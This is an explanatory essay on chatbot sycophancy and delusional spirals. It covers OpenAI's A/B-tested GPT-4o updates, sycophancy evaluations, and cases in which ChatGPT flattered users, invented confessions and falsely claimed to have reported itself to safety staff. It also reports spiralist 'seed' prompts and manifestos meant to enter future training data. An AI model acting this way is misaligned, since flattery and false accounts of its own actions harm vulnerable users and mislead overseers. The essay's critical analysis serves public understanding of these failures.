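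OpenAI's main reply, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), is that regular return visits are a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The company wrote that it tracks how often people return but does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

Time spent and return visits measure different things. A user who gets a recipe in one minute and returns the next evening for another adds almost nothing to time spent but counts fully as a daily user. A company that wanted only to hold people's attention would have no reason to value her visits. But a man who returns every evening because ChatGPT admires his theory of the universe also counts as a daily user, and counting return visits does not distinguish between the two.

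Two findings from OpenAI suggest that the distinction matters. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on tests of science and reasoning, but one of them did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers. People may have had good reasons to prefer it, such as clearer writing, but it was not much more capable. In research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that it harmed them, but it does mean that frequent use alone doesn't show that a person is doing well.

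The A/B test is weaker evidence for the users' theory than it looks. Users were more likely to return daily to HH, which was flattering, but the update also changed memory and brought in fresher data. An A/B test compares whole versions, so any of these differences could have brought people back.

There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flatter its users. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, already told its models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew HH even though it had done better on return visits, and in August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5, which angered many people who had grown attached to the old model. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users were still using GPT-4o daily shortly before its planned retirement in February 2026. These decisions suggest that OpenAI cared about more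 than return visits. But its own staff had warned it about both training on user signals and HH, and it went ahead anyway. The evidence suggests that OpenAI risked flattery to get better numbers, which is less sinister than planning to manipulate people but still hard to excuse.

A/B tests can also favour flattery without anyone intending it, much as natural selection works without a designer. Each update to a chatbot changes many behaviours at once, some accidentally. If a company releases only the versions that more people return to, it keeps whatever accidental changes bring people back. Making the chatbot more helpful can bring people back, but it is harder than making it agree with them, end every answer with an offer to do more, or avoid admitting ignorance that might send them to a competitor.

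The effect can build up quickly. Suppose that a company has *k* finalists for each update, that they differ at random in how flattering they are, and that flattery has a correlation of *ρ* with the rate at which users return. If both follow a normal distribution and the company picks the finalist with the highest return rate, the winner will on average be more flattering than the typical finalist by

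$$\Delta = \rho\, m_k$$

standard deviations, where *m*ₖ is the average highest value among *k* random draws. For five finalists it is about 1.16. With a modest correlation of 0.3, one update adds about 0.35 standard deviations. If each round of finalists varies around the previous winner by the same amount, five updates add about 1.7, and the chatbot is then more flattering than roughly 96% of the candidates that the company could have started from. Nobody in this example has measured flattery or asked for it.

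This kind of selection is still much weaker than training. Choosing one of five finalists gives the company at most 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of five), whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model after scoring a huge number of answers. HH's flattery therefore probably came mostly from its training, and the A/B test then favoured the resulting model. A company can also prevent the drift by giving someone the power to reject the winner of a test. Model Behavior objected to HH in April 2025, but the company released it anyway.

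### How OpenAI tests for sycophancy now

In its statement of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even if A/B tests looked good, and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

GPT-5 was the first big release after that. OpenAI had a grader score the model's answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations, and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in early A/B tests of the fast model, a measure it had lacked in April, and again found much less than with GPT-4o.

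These results share a weakness with the test that HH won. If OpenAI trains a model for a low sycophancy score and then evaluates it with a similar score, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects. Georgetown Law reports that experts were already worried about subtler sycophancy that would be harder to detect. It also noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

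OpenAI's later tests concentrate on users in distress. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-5 on new sets of test conversations. By 2026 it was using simulated users who keep a conversation going and react to what the model writes. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes such tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The tests measure the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. The model did about as well as its predecessor, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers on these subjects when it tried the model on real users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects.

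Long simulated conversations test for what happened to some GPT-4o users better than single questions do, because trouble can develop over many messages. But they don't replace a sycophancy test, because a chatbot that praises a bad business idea, such as a soggy cereal cafe, probably breaks no safety policy. The GPT-5.5 Instant card gives no separate score for sycophancy, so readers can't tell whether that model flatters people more or less than GPT-5 did. Readers also can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to put its testers' judgement ahead of a good A/B test result. The best evidence would be a version that users loved but OpenAI refused to release, and the public wouldn't ordinarily hear about one.

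## Chatbots that gave users false accounts of OpenAI

Users who wanted to know why ChatGPT behaved as it did in the spring of 2025 could read OpenAI's statements about the April update or ask ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that it had set out to break him and 12 other people, but there is no evidence for this. It told a recruiter in Canada that it had reported itself to OpenAI's safety staff, which OpenAI has confirmed was false. Both men's troubles began in May, after OpenAI had brought back the older version of GPT-4o, which was also flattering.

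### Eugene Torres and the confession

Eugene Torres had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice, according to The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025). He thought of it as a powerful search engine with access to a vast digital library, a belief similar to the most popular wrong answer in the Searchlight poll. He did not know that it tended to flatter people or could make things up.

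In May, after a difficult breakup, he asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer-generated imitation. ChatGPT told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. Over the next week, he came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On ChatGPT's advice, he stopped taking two medicines, took more ketamine and cut himself off from friends and family. He and his mother say he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality.

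About five days in, Torres told ChatGPT that a message advising him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. The message most likely came from a safety feature, but ChatGPT attributed it to "the Pattern's hand", which it called "panicked, clumsy and desperate". If the message did come from OpenAI, ChatGPT presented an attempt to help him as further evidence of the simulation.

ChatGPT's confession came after Torres needed $20 to renew his subscription and its ideas for raising the money failed. He demanded that it stop "gassing me up" and tell the truth. ChatGPT replied, "You were supposed to break." At first it claimed to have done this only to him, but when he kept pushing, it said there had been 12 others. It then claimed to be undergoing a "moral reformation" and gave him a plan for exposing what it had done, which included alerting OpenAI and the press.

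Jared Moore, a Stanford computer scientist who studies how chatbots respond to people in crisis, told The New York Times that ChatGPT was "just still being sycophantic". Its confession praised Torres as the first person to map the process, survive it and demand reform. His role had changed from the person chosen to escape the simulation to the person chosen to expose ChatGPT, and the 12 others made the new role grander because he now had people to save.

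Torres believed the confession, as he had believed the chatbot's earlier claims. When the article appeared in June, he thought he was corresponding with a sentient AI and had to stop OpenAI from removing the AI's morality. He had sent an urgent message to the company's customer support and received no answer.

The newspaper's technology reporters had received "quite a few" messages from people ChatGPT had told to blow the whistle on something. A post on OpenAI's forum, *A Story of a Gullible User Who Tried to Contact OpenAI Staff*, describes a milder case. ChatGPT praised the writer for asking rare questions, then told them they had made a critical discovery in the system and should report it to OpenAI's headquarters. The writer did, and later decided ChatGPT had misled them.

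Second-hand reports can credit a chatbot with a theory that may have been the user's own. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media* summarises the case of a man who fell in love with an AI character, and says ChatGPT told him OpenAI had killed her. In the original article, the man tells his father this, and it is unclear who suggested it first. There is much less doubt about Torres's case because he gave the newspaper his transcript of more than 2,000 pages.

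### Allan Brooks and the reports that ChatGPT never filed

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent 300 hours on a conversation that convinced him he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. He asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a syndicated analysis of his transcript in the newspaper DT Next, reports that he wrote to the US National Security Agency and others at ChatGPT's urging. When almost nobody replied, ChatGPT told him that his findings were too serious for people to answer and that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

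Brooks stopped believing in the discovery after describing it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features", but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks had kept asking for evidence and gave up the belief when he got some, so the belief was not strictly a delusion, although the conversation fits the description of a delusional spiral.

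Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which eventually admitted that the discovery was not real, and asked it to report itself to OpenAI. Brooks's lawyers quote its replies in Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*. ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It said that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for proof, it wrote that the chat was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident" and listed the grounds, including psychological harm and "false technical validation".

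Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years, reviewed the transcript with Brooks's permission and published an analysis in October 2025. According to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, Adler explains that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether OpenAI's automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Yet ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler began to doubt his own knowledge and asked OpenAI whether it had added such a function. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company confirmed it had not.

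OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. It mentioned professional help, stronger safeguards on sensitive topics and reminders to take breaks, none of which would stop a chatbot from claiming to have filed a report.

Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, concludes that "nothing had happened" when ChatGPT said it was raising the alarm. That goes further than Adler's finding. OpenAI does monitor conversations automatically. In a letter to a Canadian minister, it said an automated system had flagged an account in June 2025 and the case then went to human reviewers. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI also has people review chats in which users threaten serious harm to others. Brooks's chat may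 have raised a flag that nobody acted on, or none at all, and ChatGPT had no access to that information. Its claim to be raising the alarm was believable partly because it resembled what OpenAI really does.

While ChatGPT was giving Brooks a detailed and sympathetic account of what OpenAI was doing about his complaint, he was also emailing OpenAI's support staff. The first replies were formulaic and seemed to come from an AI system. By Adler's account, they became increasingly generic, and one explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Eventually someone who appeared to be human wrote that the case went "beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards".

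The reporting form may not have served Brooks better. In September 2025, researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old to send OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers. They received one reply in two weeks, and it didn't say which report it was answering, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have read the other 19, but the researchers could not tell. A user who suspects a cover-up can easily see such silence as part of it, and ChatGPT had already led Brooks to take silence as a sign of his importance.

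Adler also ran classifiers, programs that label text automatically, on one of Brooks's longer conversations. OpenAI had developed them with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and released them publicly. They marked 83% of ChatGPT's messages there as over-validating, 86% as showing unwavering agreement and 91% as affirming that Brooks was unique. These figures cover a little over 200 messages out of more than 5,000 exchanges, though Landymore presents two of them as if they covered all of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Adler noted that the rate varied between conversations. The results show that OpenAI had a way to detect the flattery, but whether it was running these tools on live chats is not public.

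Brooks has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and for selling a defective product without adequate warnings. His lawyers allege that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to be addictive and deceptive, a claim that goes well beyond what the evidence on the April update supports. The case became part of coordinated lawsuits in California on 3 February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

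### Where the stories came from

When ChatGPT writes a reply, it normally has no access to OpenAI's logs, its staff's decisions or anyone else's chats. It can give a decent general description of how companies train chatbots, because its training documents include public articles about OpenAI. Those documents also include plenty of fiction about machines that deceive people. If a user asks what OpenAI is doing about his particular conversation, ChatGPT has no information about it but can still write a fluent answer.

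| What ChatGPT told the user | What it would have needed | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| It had tried to break 12 other people (Torres) | Other users' conversations | Nobody has found the 12 |
| It had sent the chat to OpenAI's safety staff (Brooks) | A reporting tool | OpenAI confirmed that there was none |
| His distress had triggered a flag (Brooks) | OpenAI's monitoring records | OpenAI has automatic flags, but ChatGPT cannot see them |
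| It could work on its own while he slept (Brooks) | A way to keep running between messages | It could not do this |

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed part of Brooks's transcript, calls chatbots "improv machines". An improvising actor accepts what has happened in the scene and adds to it. Torres had accused ChatGPT of deceiving him, so a confession was a natural next line. Brooks had demanded a report, so ChatGPT said it had filed one. Sycophancy has a similar effect, because a sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with whatever the user already suspects, even when the user is accusing it of something.

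ChatGPT also confessed to Brooks, but gave a very different account. It told him that it was trained to follow logic and pattern, "to help construct, not to deceive", and that it should have broken the feedback loop their conversation had become. Torres had suspected malice and was told about a plan to break people, while Brooks felt let down by a partner and got a remorseful apology. If both confessions accurately described ChatGPT's intentions, it meant to harm one man and help the other at about the same time. It is much simpler to suppose that ChatGPT wrote each confession to fit the conversation. The one Brooks got is closer to the truth, but anyone who had read the transcript and an article on sycophancy could have written it.

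An experiment in the DT Next article supports this explanation. Reporters gave excerpts from Brooks's conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each model for the next reply. Regardless of where in the conversation they took over, both models responded much as ChatGPT had, affirming his supposed breakthroughs. Gemini had rejected the same discovery when Brooks described it in the first message of a conversation. The reporters supplied fewer than 20 messages each time and apparently did not test the claims about OpenAI's safety staff. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a conversation shapes the next reply, but not how readily other models would invent a report.

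Chatbots also make false statements about their companies in ordinary conversations. In *Security Risk*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a first-time user of GPT-4 describes asking whether it would store their personal information. It assured them that the information would be deleted, and later suggested emailing OpenAI to keep the conversation from being saved or used for training. The company's reply showed that this was wrong. The user had no strange beliefs and had asked a sensible question, but the chatbot could not look up the answer.

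### Why a confession is so convincing

People take a confession seriously because the person confessing usually knows what happened and has little reason to invent it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on this:

$$\frac{P(\text{plot}\mid\text{confession})}{P(\text{no plot}\mid\text{confession})}=\frac{P(\text{plot})}{P(\text{no plot})}\times\frac{P(\text{confession}\mid\text{plot})}{P(\text{confession}\mid\text{no plot})}$$

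Suppose a user thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT to break people, or odds of 1 to 19. An OpenAI engineer then confesses to her. If an engineer would confess 90% of the time when there was a plot and 1% of the time when there wasn't, the confession is 90 times as likely if the plot is real. Her odds should rise to 90 to 19, or about 83%. But if ChatGPT confesses to 90% of the people who accuse it, whether or not there is a plot, its confession is not evidence of one, and she should stay at 5%. If she treats ChatGPT's confession like the engineer's, she will move from 5% to 83% without having learned anything about OpenAI.

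Asking ChatGPT again gave Brooks little new evidence. Ten independent experts whose answers each doubled the odds in favour of his discovery would together have raised the odds about a thousandfold. But ChatGPT's 50 reassurances were not independent, because it wrote each one as a continuation of a story in which the discovery was real. One answer from Gemini was better evidence than all 50, because Gemini had not taken part in that story.

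Brooks's lawyers make a similar mistake about what ChatGPT can reveal. After Brooks stopped believing the illusion, ChatGPT listed what the three weeks had done to him, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies. In the Tech Justice Law Project's complaint, his lawyers argue that this list indicates "that the product and OpenAI were aware" of what he was going through. But ChatGPT could have drawn the list from the conversation, because Brooks had been writing to it about his life and his messages to the agencies all along. OpenAI had the text on its servers, but the list does not show that anybody there had read it.

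The word "lie" adds to the confusion. Willison (2023) argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that warning the public matters more than debating the right term. The word works well as a warning, but it misleads users who already suspect the chatbot, because it implies that the chatbot knows the truth and might reveal it if pressed. When Torres kept pressing, he got a more elaborate story each time.

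### Why it looks as if the conversation changed the model

Torres thought that ChatGPT had reformed during their conversation and that OpenAI might undo the change. But chatting does not change a model's weights, so OpenAI had no such change to undo.

He may still have seen a real difference. Once the confession was part of the conversation, ChatGPT's later replies continued from it, and a chatbot that has just promised to put truth first will probably keep talking about truth. This can look like a change of character, even though another user opening ChatGPT at that moment would have found it unchanged.

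Until OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, opening a new chat was often a good way to check. The feature was on by default, and with it on, a fresh chat is "actually not fresh", as Toner puts it. A user who opens one to see whether ChatGPT is still reformed may find the same tone and the same mission, and conclude that the model itself has changed. If she later deletes her saved memories, or OpenAI releases an update, the personality may fade, and it will look to her as if the company has removed it, which is what Torres feared.

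She can get a better answer by asking ChatGPT from a friend's account, where a change to the model would normally still show up but her stored notes would not. The friend should ask neutrally, without mentioning the confession, because a leading question could prompt ChatGPT to repeat the story.

The complaint conflates ChatGPT's memory feature with memorisation. It first describes the feature as a model's tendency "to recall and reproduce specific training data", but a few lines later correctly describes it as saving details from a user's chats.

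It is unclear how much the memory feature contributed to these cases. DT Next notes that reports of delusional chats seemed to increase around the time the feature arrived. But GPT-4o was also unusually flattering that spring, and press coverage may have led more people to come forward. The feature is also not necessary for a spiral, since at least one person's began several months before OpenAI expanded it.

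### A breakdown that drew on AI safety

Anthony Tan, a technology founder who had written a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions, began discussing philosophy with ChatGPT in September 2024. In *Surviving AI Psychosis*, published by the magazine Reboot, Tan recounts that he set out to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human values and instructions. He wanted a moral framework that people and machines could share. ChatGPT praised his perspective as unique and endorsed every connection he made, and over the months he came to feel essential to humanity's survival.

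He also became preoccupied with the simulation hypothesis, which had drawn in Torres too. In December he felt that the CIA, the Chinese Communist Party and a superintelligent AI were watching him, and he sent friends paranoid messages. His roommate and a friend persuaded him to go to hospital. There he believed he was an AI made by Google, and that a robotic therapy cat was the envoy of Roko's Basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that punishes people who did not help create it. He began to recover after two weeks, with medication and sleep, and went home within another week.

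Tan sees ChatGPT as one of several causes of his breakdown. He had exams coming up, had not slept for several days, had taken a cannabis edible to help him sleep, and had been through a similar but less severe breakdown before. But he argues that ChatGPT played a central part, because for months it had encouraged the ideas that later became his delusions. His account of those ideas is more reliable than his view of what caused the breakdown, since nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot.

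ChatGPT also played a smaller part in Tan's beliefs about AI companies than it did in the other two cases. He does not report that it told him anything about Google. He thought he was AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, because his hospital room was A1. His conversations with ChatGPT had given him the ideas that the world might be a simulation and that an AI could be a person, and he worked out his own place in the simulation from his surroundings.

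Tan's training did not protect him, just as four years at OpenAI did not stop Adler from wondering whether ChatGPT could report itself. Knowing the field may even have made the early signs harder to spot. Serious researchers work on alignment and worry that advanced AI could endanger humanity, so friends who heard that Tan was working on alignment had no particular reason for alarm. The few he told about the project were supportive, but he had not told them how much of it he was doing with ChatGPT.

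## Delusions about AI companies in chat logs and case reports

Torres feared that OpenAI would take away his chatbot's morality, and Tan felt that a superintelligent AI was watching him. It is hard to tell from single cases what part such beliefs play in a breakdown. If a man becomes convinced that OpenAI is running a secret experiment on him, his idea of how companies test chatbots may have started the delusion. Alternatively, he may have been about to develop one anyway, and the idea only led him to accuse OpenAI instead of his neighbours. Or he may have picked up the idea during long nights of chatting, while the lack of sleep caused the delusion. A good explanation of A/B tests could have prevented the delusion only if the idea started it.

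### Technology in older delusions

People had delusions about machines long before chatbots. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that the machine's parts included invisible wires connected to the patient's bed. In the 2000s, the psychiatrist Joel Gold and his brother Ian, a philosopher, described patients who thought hidden cameras were filming them for a television show, like the hero of the 1998 film *The Truman Show*.

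People develop delusions with or without electricity and television, so these technologies probably shaped what the patients' delusions were about rather than causing their illness. AI companies may just be the newest subject. But unlike a wire, a chatbot answers the patient and may agree with him. The patients were also wrong about the cameras, whereas OpenAI does store conversations and run tests on users without their knowledge. A doctor therefore can't treat a patient's claim that a company is recording and testing him as a symptom in itself. She has to find out what he thinks the test is for and whether anything would change his mind.

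### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that they had suffered psychological harm. Some had answered a survey between September 2025 and January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions. Two users account for almost half of the messages.

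The team drew up 28 codes, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash decide which codes applied to each message. To check its work, three people judged each of 560 sample messages. Gemini agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time, but two raters will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

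Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance alone would produce about 49% agreement in this sample, so kappa is (0.779 − 0.489)/(1 − 0.489), or about 0.57. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.61 on a similar measure.

Gemini's errors were mostly false positives. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, it marked a code as present 49 times, while the human majority did so 25 times. The study's percentages, such as the 15.5% of user messages flagged as showing delusional thinking, may therefore be too high.

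Agreement was worst on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, a code that covers claims like ChatGPT's promise to report itself to OpenAI, which Brooks believed. Gemini's kappa with the human majority on this code was 0.08, and the human raters' kappa with each other was only 0.45. The study can't establish how often chatbots made such claims.

The team's short summaries of the logs reveal more about users' beliefs than the counts do. Three users felt that somebody was watching them:

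- After conversations about science fiction, one user came to believe that they had supernatural powers and that "others" were watching. They told the chatbot they would stop paying "the corporation that keeps you enslaved in here".
- Another thought the chatbot was building a special AI system for them. They used a ritual greeting to check that they were talking to the same chatbot as before.
- The last believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that they had to kill its employees. This person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

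A different user tried to test the chatbot's claims by showing it contradictory articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". The quotation doesn't specify who "they" are, so a user who already distrusted AI companies could easily have taken it to mean those companies.

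Moore and colleagues found that users often feared the erasure of "their" conscious chatbot, and that this fear appeared to fuel delusions about the companies. The accusation of genocide shows how that could happen. The user was right that OpenAI changes and retires its models. But to someone certain that the chatbot is a person, retiring a model can look like killing, or like mass murder if it talks to millions of people. The accusation came from the user's certainty about sentience, so a clearer explanation of model updates would probably not have helped, and might even have looked like a confession.

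In this case, knowledge of what the company does gave a delusion its target. None of the 19 summaries mentions a belief about training or experiments.

### Reports from users and their families

Researchers at King's College London studied many more cases, with less detail on each. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) examined 185 accounts of harm that the Human Line Project had gathered through an online form between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90.

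Pairs of clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions. Of these, 58 included grandiose beliefs (overestimating one's own powers or importance), 35 included persecutory beliefs, and 47 included a belief that the AI was conscious. An account could include more than one of these. The clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a delusion was present (kappa of 0.52), partly because short accounts often did not describe how firmly the person held the belief. Ten more accounts mentioned a belief in AI consciousness without describing a clear delusion.

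The King's team suggests that grandiose beliefs may have outnumbered persecutory ones because chatbots flatter people. The two kinds of belief can also occur together, as when ChatGPT told Brooks that his discovery was important enough for a security agency to watch him.

These numbers depend partly on the questions on the form. It included a direct question for relatives and friends about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real, and 46% of their accounts mentioned such a belief, compared with 17% of users' own accounts. It included no question about what anyone believed about training or experiments. The clinicians recorded "conspiracy beliefs" in 17 of the 185 accounts, but not whom these people suspected.

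In the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI released its sycophantic update and expanded ChatGPT's memory in April, but also that more people were using chatbots. The timing of the form may have exaggerated the peak. It opened in August 2025, when newspapers were reporting many such cases, so people harmed that summer were especially likely to hear of it. People whose harm began in January 2026 had only a few weeks to respond.

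Interviews give some evidence about whether unusual beliefs about AI come before the spiral. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through one. Participants often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or grand theories. Several then came to see the chatbot as "sentient", "alive" or an "emergent consciousness". If they remember the order correctly, the new belief about AI was part of the spiral and did not start it. The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, quotes one person who afterwards tried to get the chatbot that had misled them to help analyse the spiral.

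The three studies' samples are not independent. The Human Line Project supplied the accounts for the King's study and some of the Stanford logs, and many people who shared their logs also took part in the interviews.

### Spiralism and the next model's training data

Some users act on their beliefs about how chatbots are trained. In early April 2025, many people began announcing on Reddit that their ChatGPT had "awakened". CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a post that appears to come from a user until the line "I, Nexis, wrote it." Nexis is the chatbot's persona, the character it plays.

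Lopez looked through hundreds of such accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). The personas wrote constantly about spirals, consciousness and AI rights, and she called their shared ideas spiralism. She estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which draws on a report in The Verge, but the number is uncertain. She considers psychosis the exception among these users, so most of them shouldn't be grouped with the patients in the clinical studies, even if they hold false beliefs about their chatbot.

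Lopez blames an update on 27 March more than the notorious one in late April, because the cases multiplied at the start of April. If she is right, OpenAI did not remove the cause when it returned to the late-March version.

The users and their personas produce several kinds of text. "Seeds" are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. "Spores" describe a particular persona in enough detail to revive it later or in another company's model. They also write long manifestos, and Lopez reports that an explicit purpose of many is to get spiralism into the training data of the next generation of models.

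Seeds can work immediately, without any training, because a pasted seed becomes part of the conversation. When Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, about half produced the right kind of persona. One of the Stanford users similarly pasted a message describing "her" as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed" into one conversation after another. This was a sound way to keep a chatbot in character, but the chatbot told the user that they had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

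The theory behind the manifestos is also partly right. Companies pre-train models on public text from the internet, so a manifesto posted in 2025 could be in a later model's training data. That model might then recognise spiralism and imitate it on request, because models can learn rare and distinctive phrases from relatively few examples.

But the persona itself does not survive this way. A new model has different weights and learns from a manifesto the same way it learns from a Sherlock Holmes story. It can write as Holmes when asked, but it does not answer a request for a recipe as Holmes. A chatbot's usual character depends largely on the training that follows pre-training. Developers also commonly remove duplicates from their data, so posting one manifesto in a dozen forums may have little more effect than posting it once.

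The amount of text is also small. If 10,000 accounts each published 100 texts of 500 words, they would produce 500 million words, or one word in every 20,000 in a collection of ten trillion. This could be enough to teach a model what spiralism is, but it is unlikely to change how the model normally talks.

Users would also find it hard to tell whether their plan had worked. Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before spiralism appeared. So a later model that starts talking about spirals may not have learned to do so from the manifestos. Models were also trained on plenty of mystical writing and science fiction, which are full of awakenings and hidden knowledge.

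Some users were upset to find their own insights in other people's posts and thought someone had leaked or stolen them. They had the same worry as Mestre, the biologist, but with much less reason. Thousands of people were having similar conversations with the same model, so many would have received similar insights even if nobody had trained on anyone's chats.

One reader argued in a comment on the article that users' beliefs explain their behaviour better than Lopez's comparison with parasites does. Someone who thinks a sentient being is in distress may well post strange texts to help it, which the reader called misguided altruism. Lopez replied that altruism was part of it, but that the personas also made people feel important. On either account, the theory of training gives people a way to act on a belief they already hold. In Lopez's timeline, the awakenings came in April, the introductions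 on Reddit in May and the projects in June.

According to TechRepublic, posts about spiralism dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, although about half of the accounts Lopez had first recorded were still active. The drop suggests that the movement depended more on GPT-4o than on anything its followers had planted for later models.

Lopez advises AI companies to remove spiralist text from their training data. If a company did this, users who suspected it of keeping their personas out of new models would be right, even if they were wrong about its reasons.

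### How agreement can turn into certainty

Believing that chatbots report the facts impartially could plausibly help cause a false belief. Torres, who thought of ChatGPT as a search engine, believed something like this. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test what happens when such a user talks to a sycophantic chatbot. Their simulated user reasons perfectly, so any mistakes come from the evidence she receives or her assumptions about the chatbot.

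Suppose that she wonders whether OpenAI has singled her out for an experiment, and that it has not. She starts at 50%. In each round, she voices an opinion, choosing at random in proportion to her belief, so at 70% confidence she voices the suspicion 70% of the time. The chatbot sees two facts and reports one. Because there is no experiment, each fact has a 2/5 chance of pointing to one and a 3/5 chance of pointing the other way. If there were an experiment, these chances would be reversed. After one report that points to an experiment, Bayes' rule gives

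$$\frac{P(\text{experiment}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{no experiment}\mid\text{report})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{3/5}{2/5}=1.5,$$

and her confidence rises to 60%. Every further report of this kind multiplies the odds by 1.5, and every report against divides them by 1.5. Once she has heard twelve more for than against, the odds are about 130 to 1, and she is over 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

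An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. If it does this in a share *π* of its replies, and her confidence in the false idea is *q*, the chance that the next report supports that idea is

$$\pi q+(1-\pi)\times 0.4.$$

| Reports for the false idea, minus reports against | Her confidence in it | Chance that the next report supports it: impartial chatbot | Sycophantic half the time | Always sycophantic |
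|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 40% | 55% | 69% |
| 4 | 84% | 40% | 62% | 84% |
| 12 | 99% | 40% | 70% | 99% |

An impartial chatbot's replies are more likely to correct the user than to mislead her, whatever she believes. If the chatbot is sycophantic half the time, this is true only until she is 60% sure of the false idea. Beyond that point, each reply is more likely to mislead her. The chatbot has no plan to convince her of anything, and if her first few guesses had been right, it would have helped her become certain of the truth.

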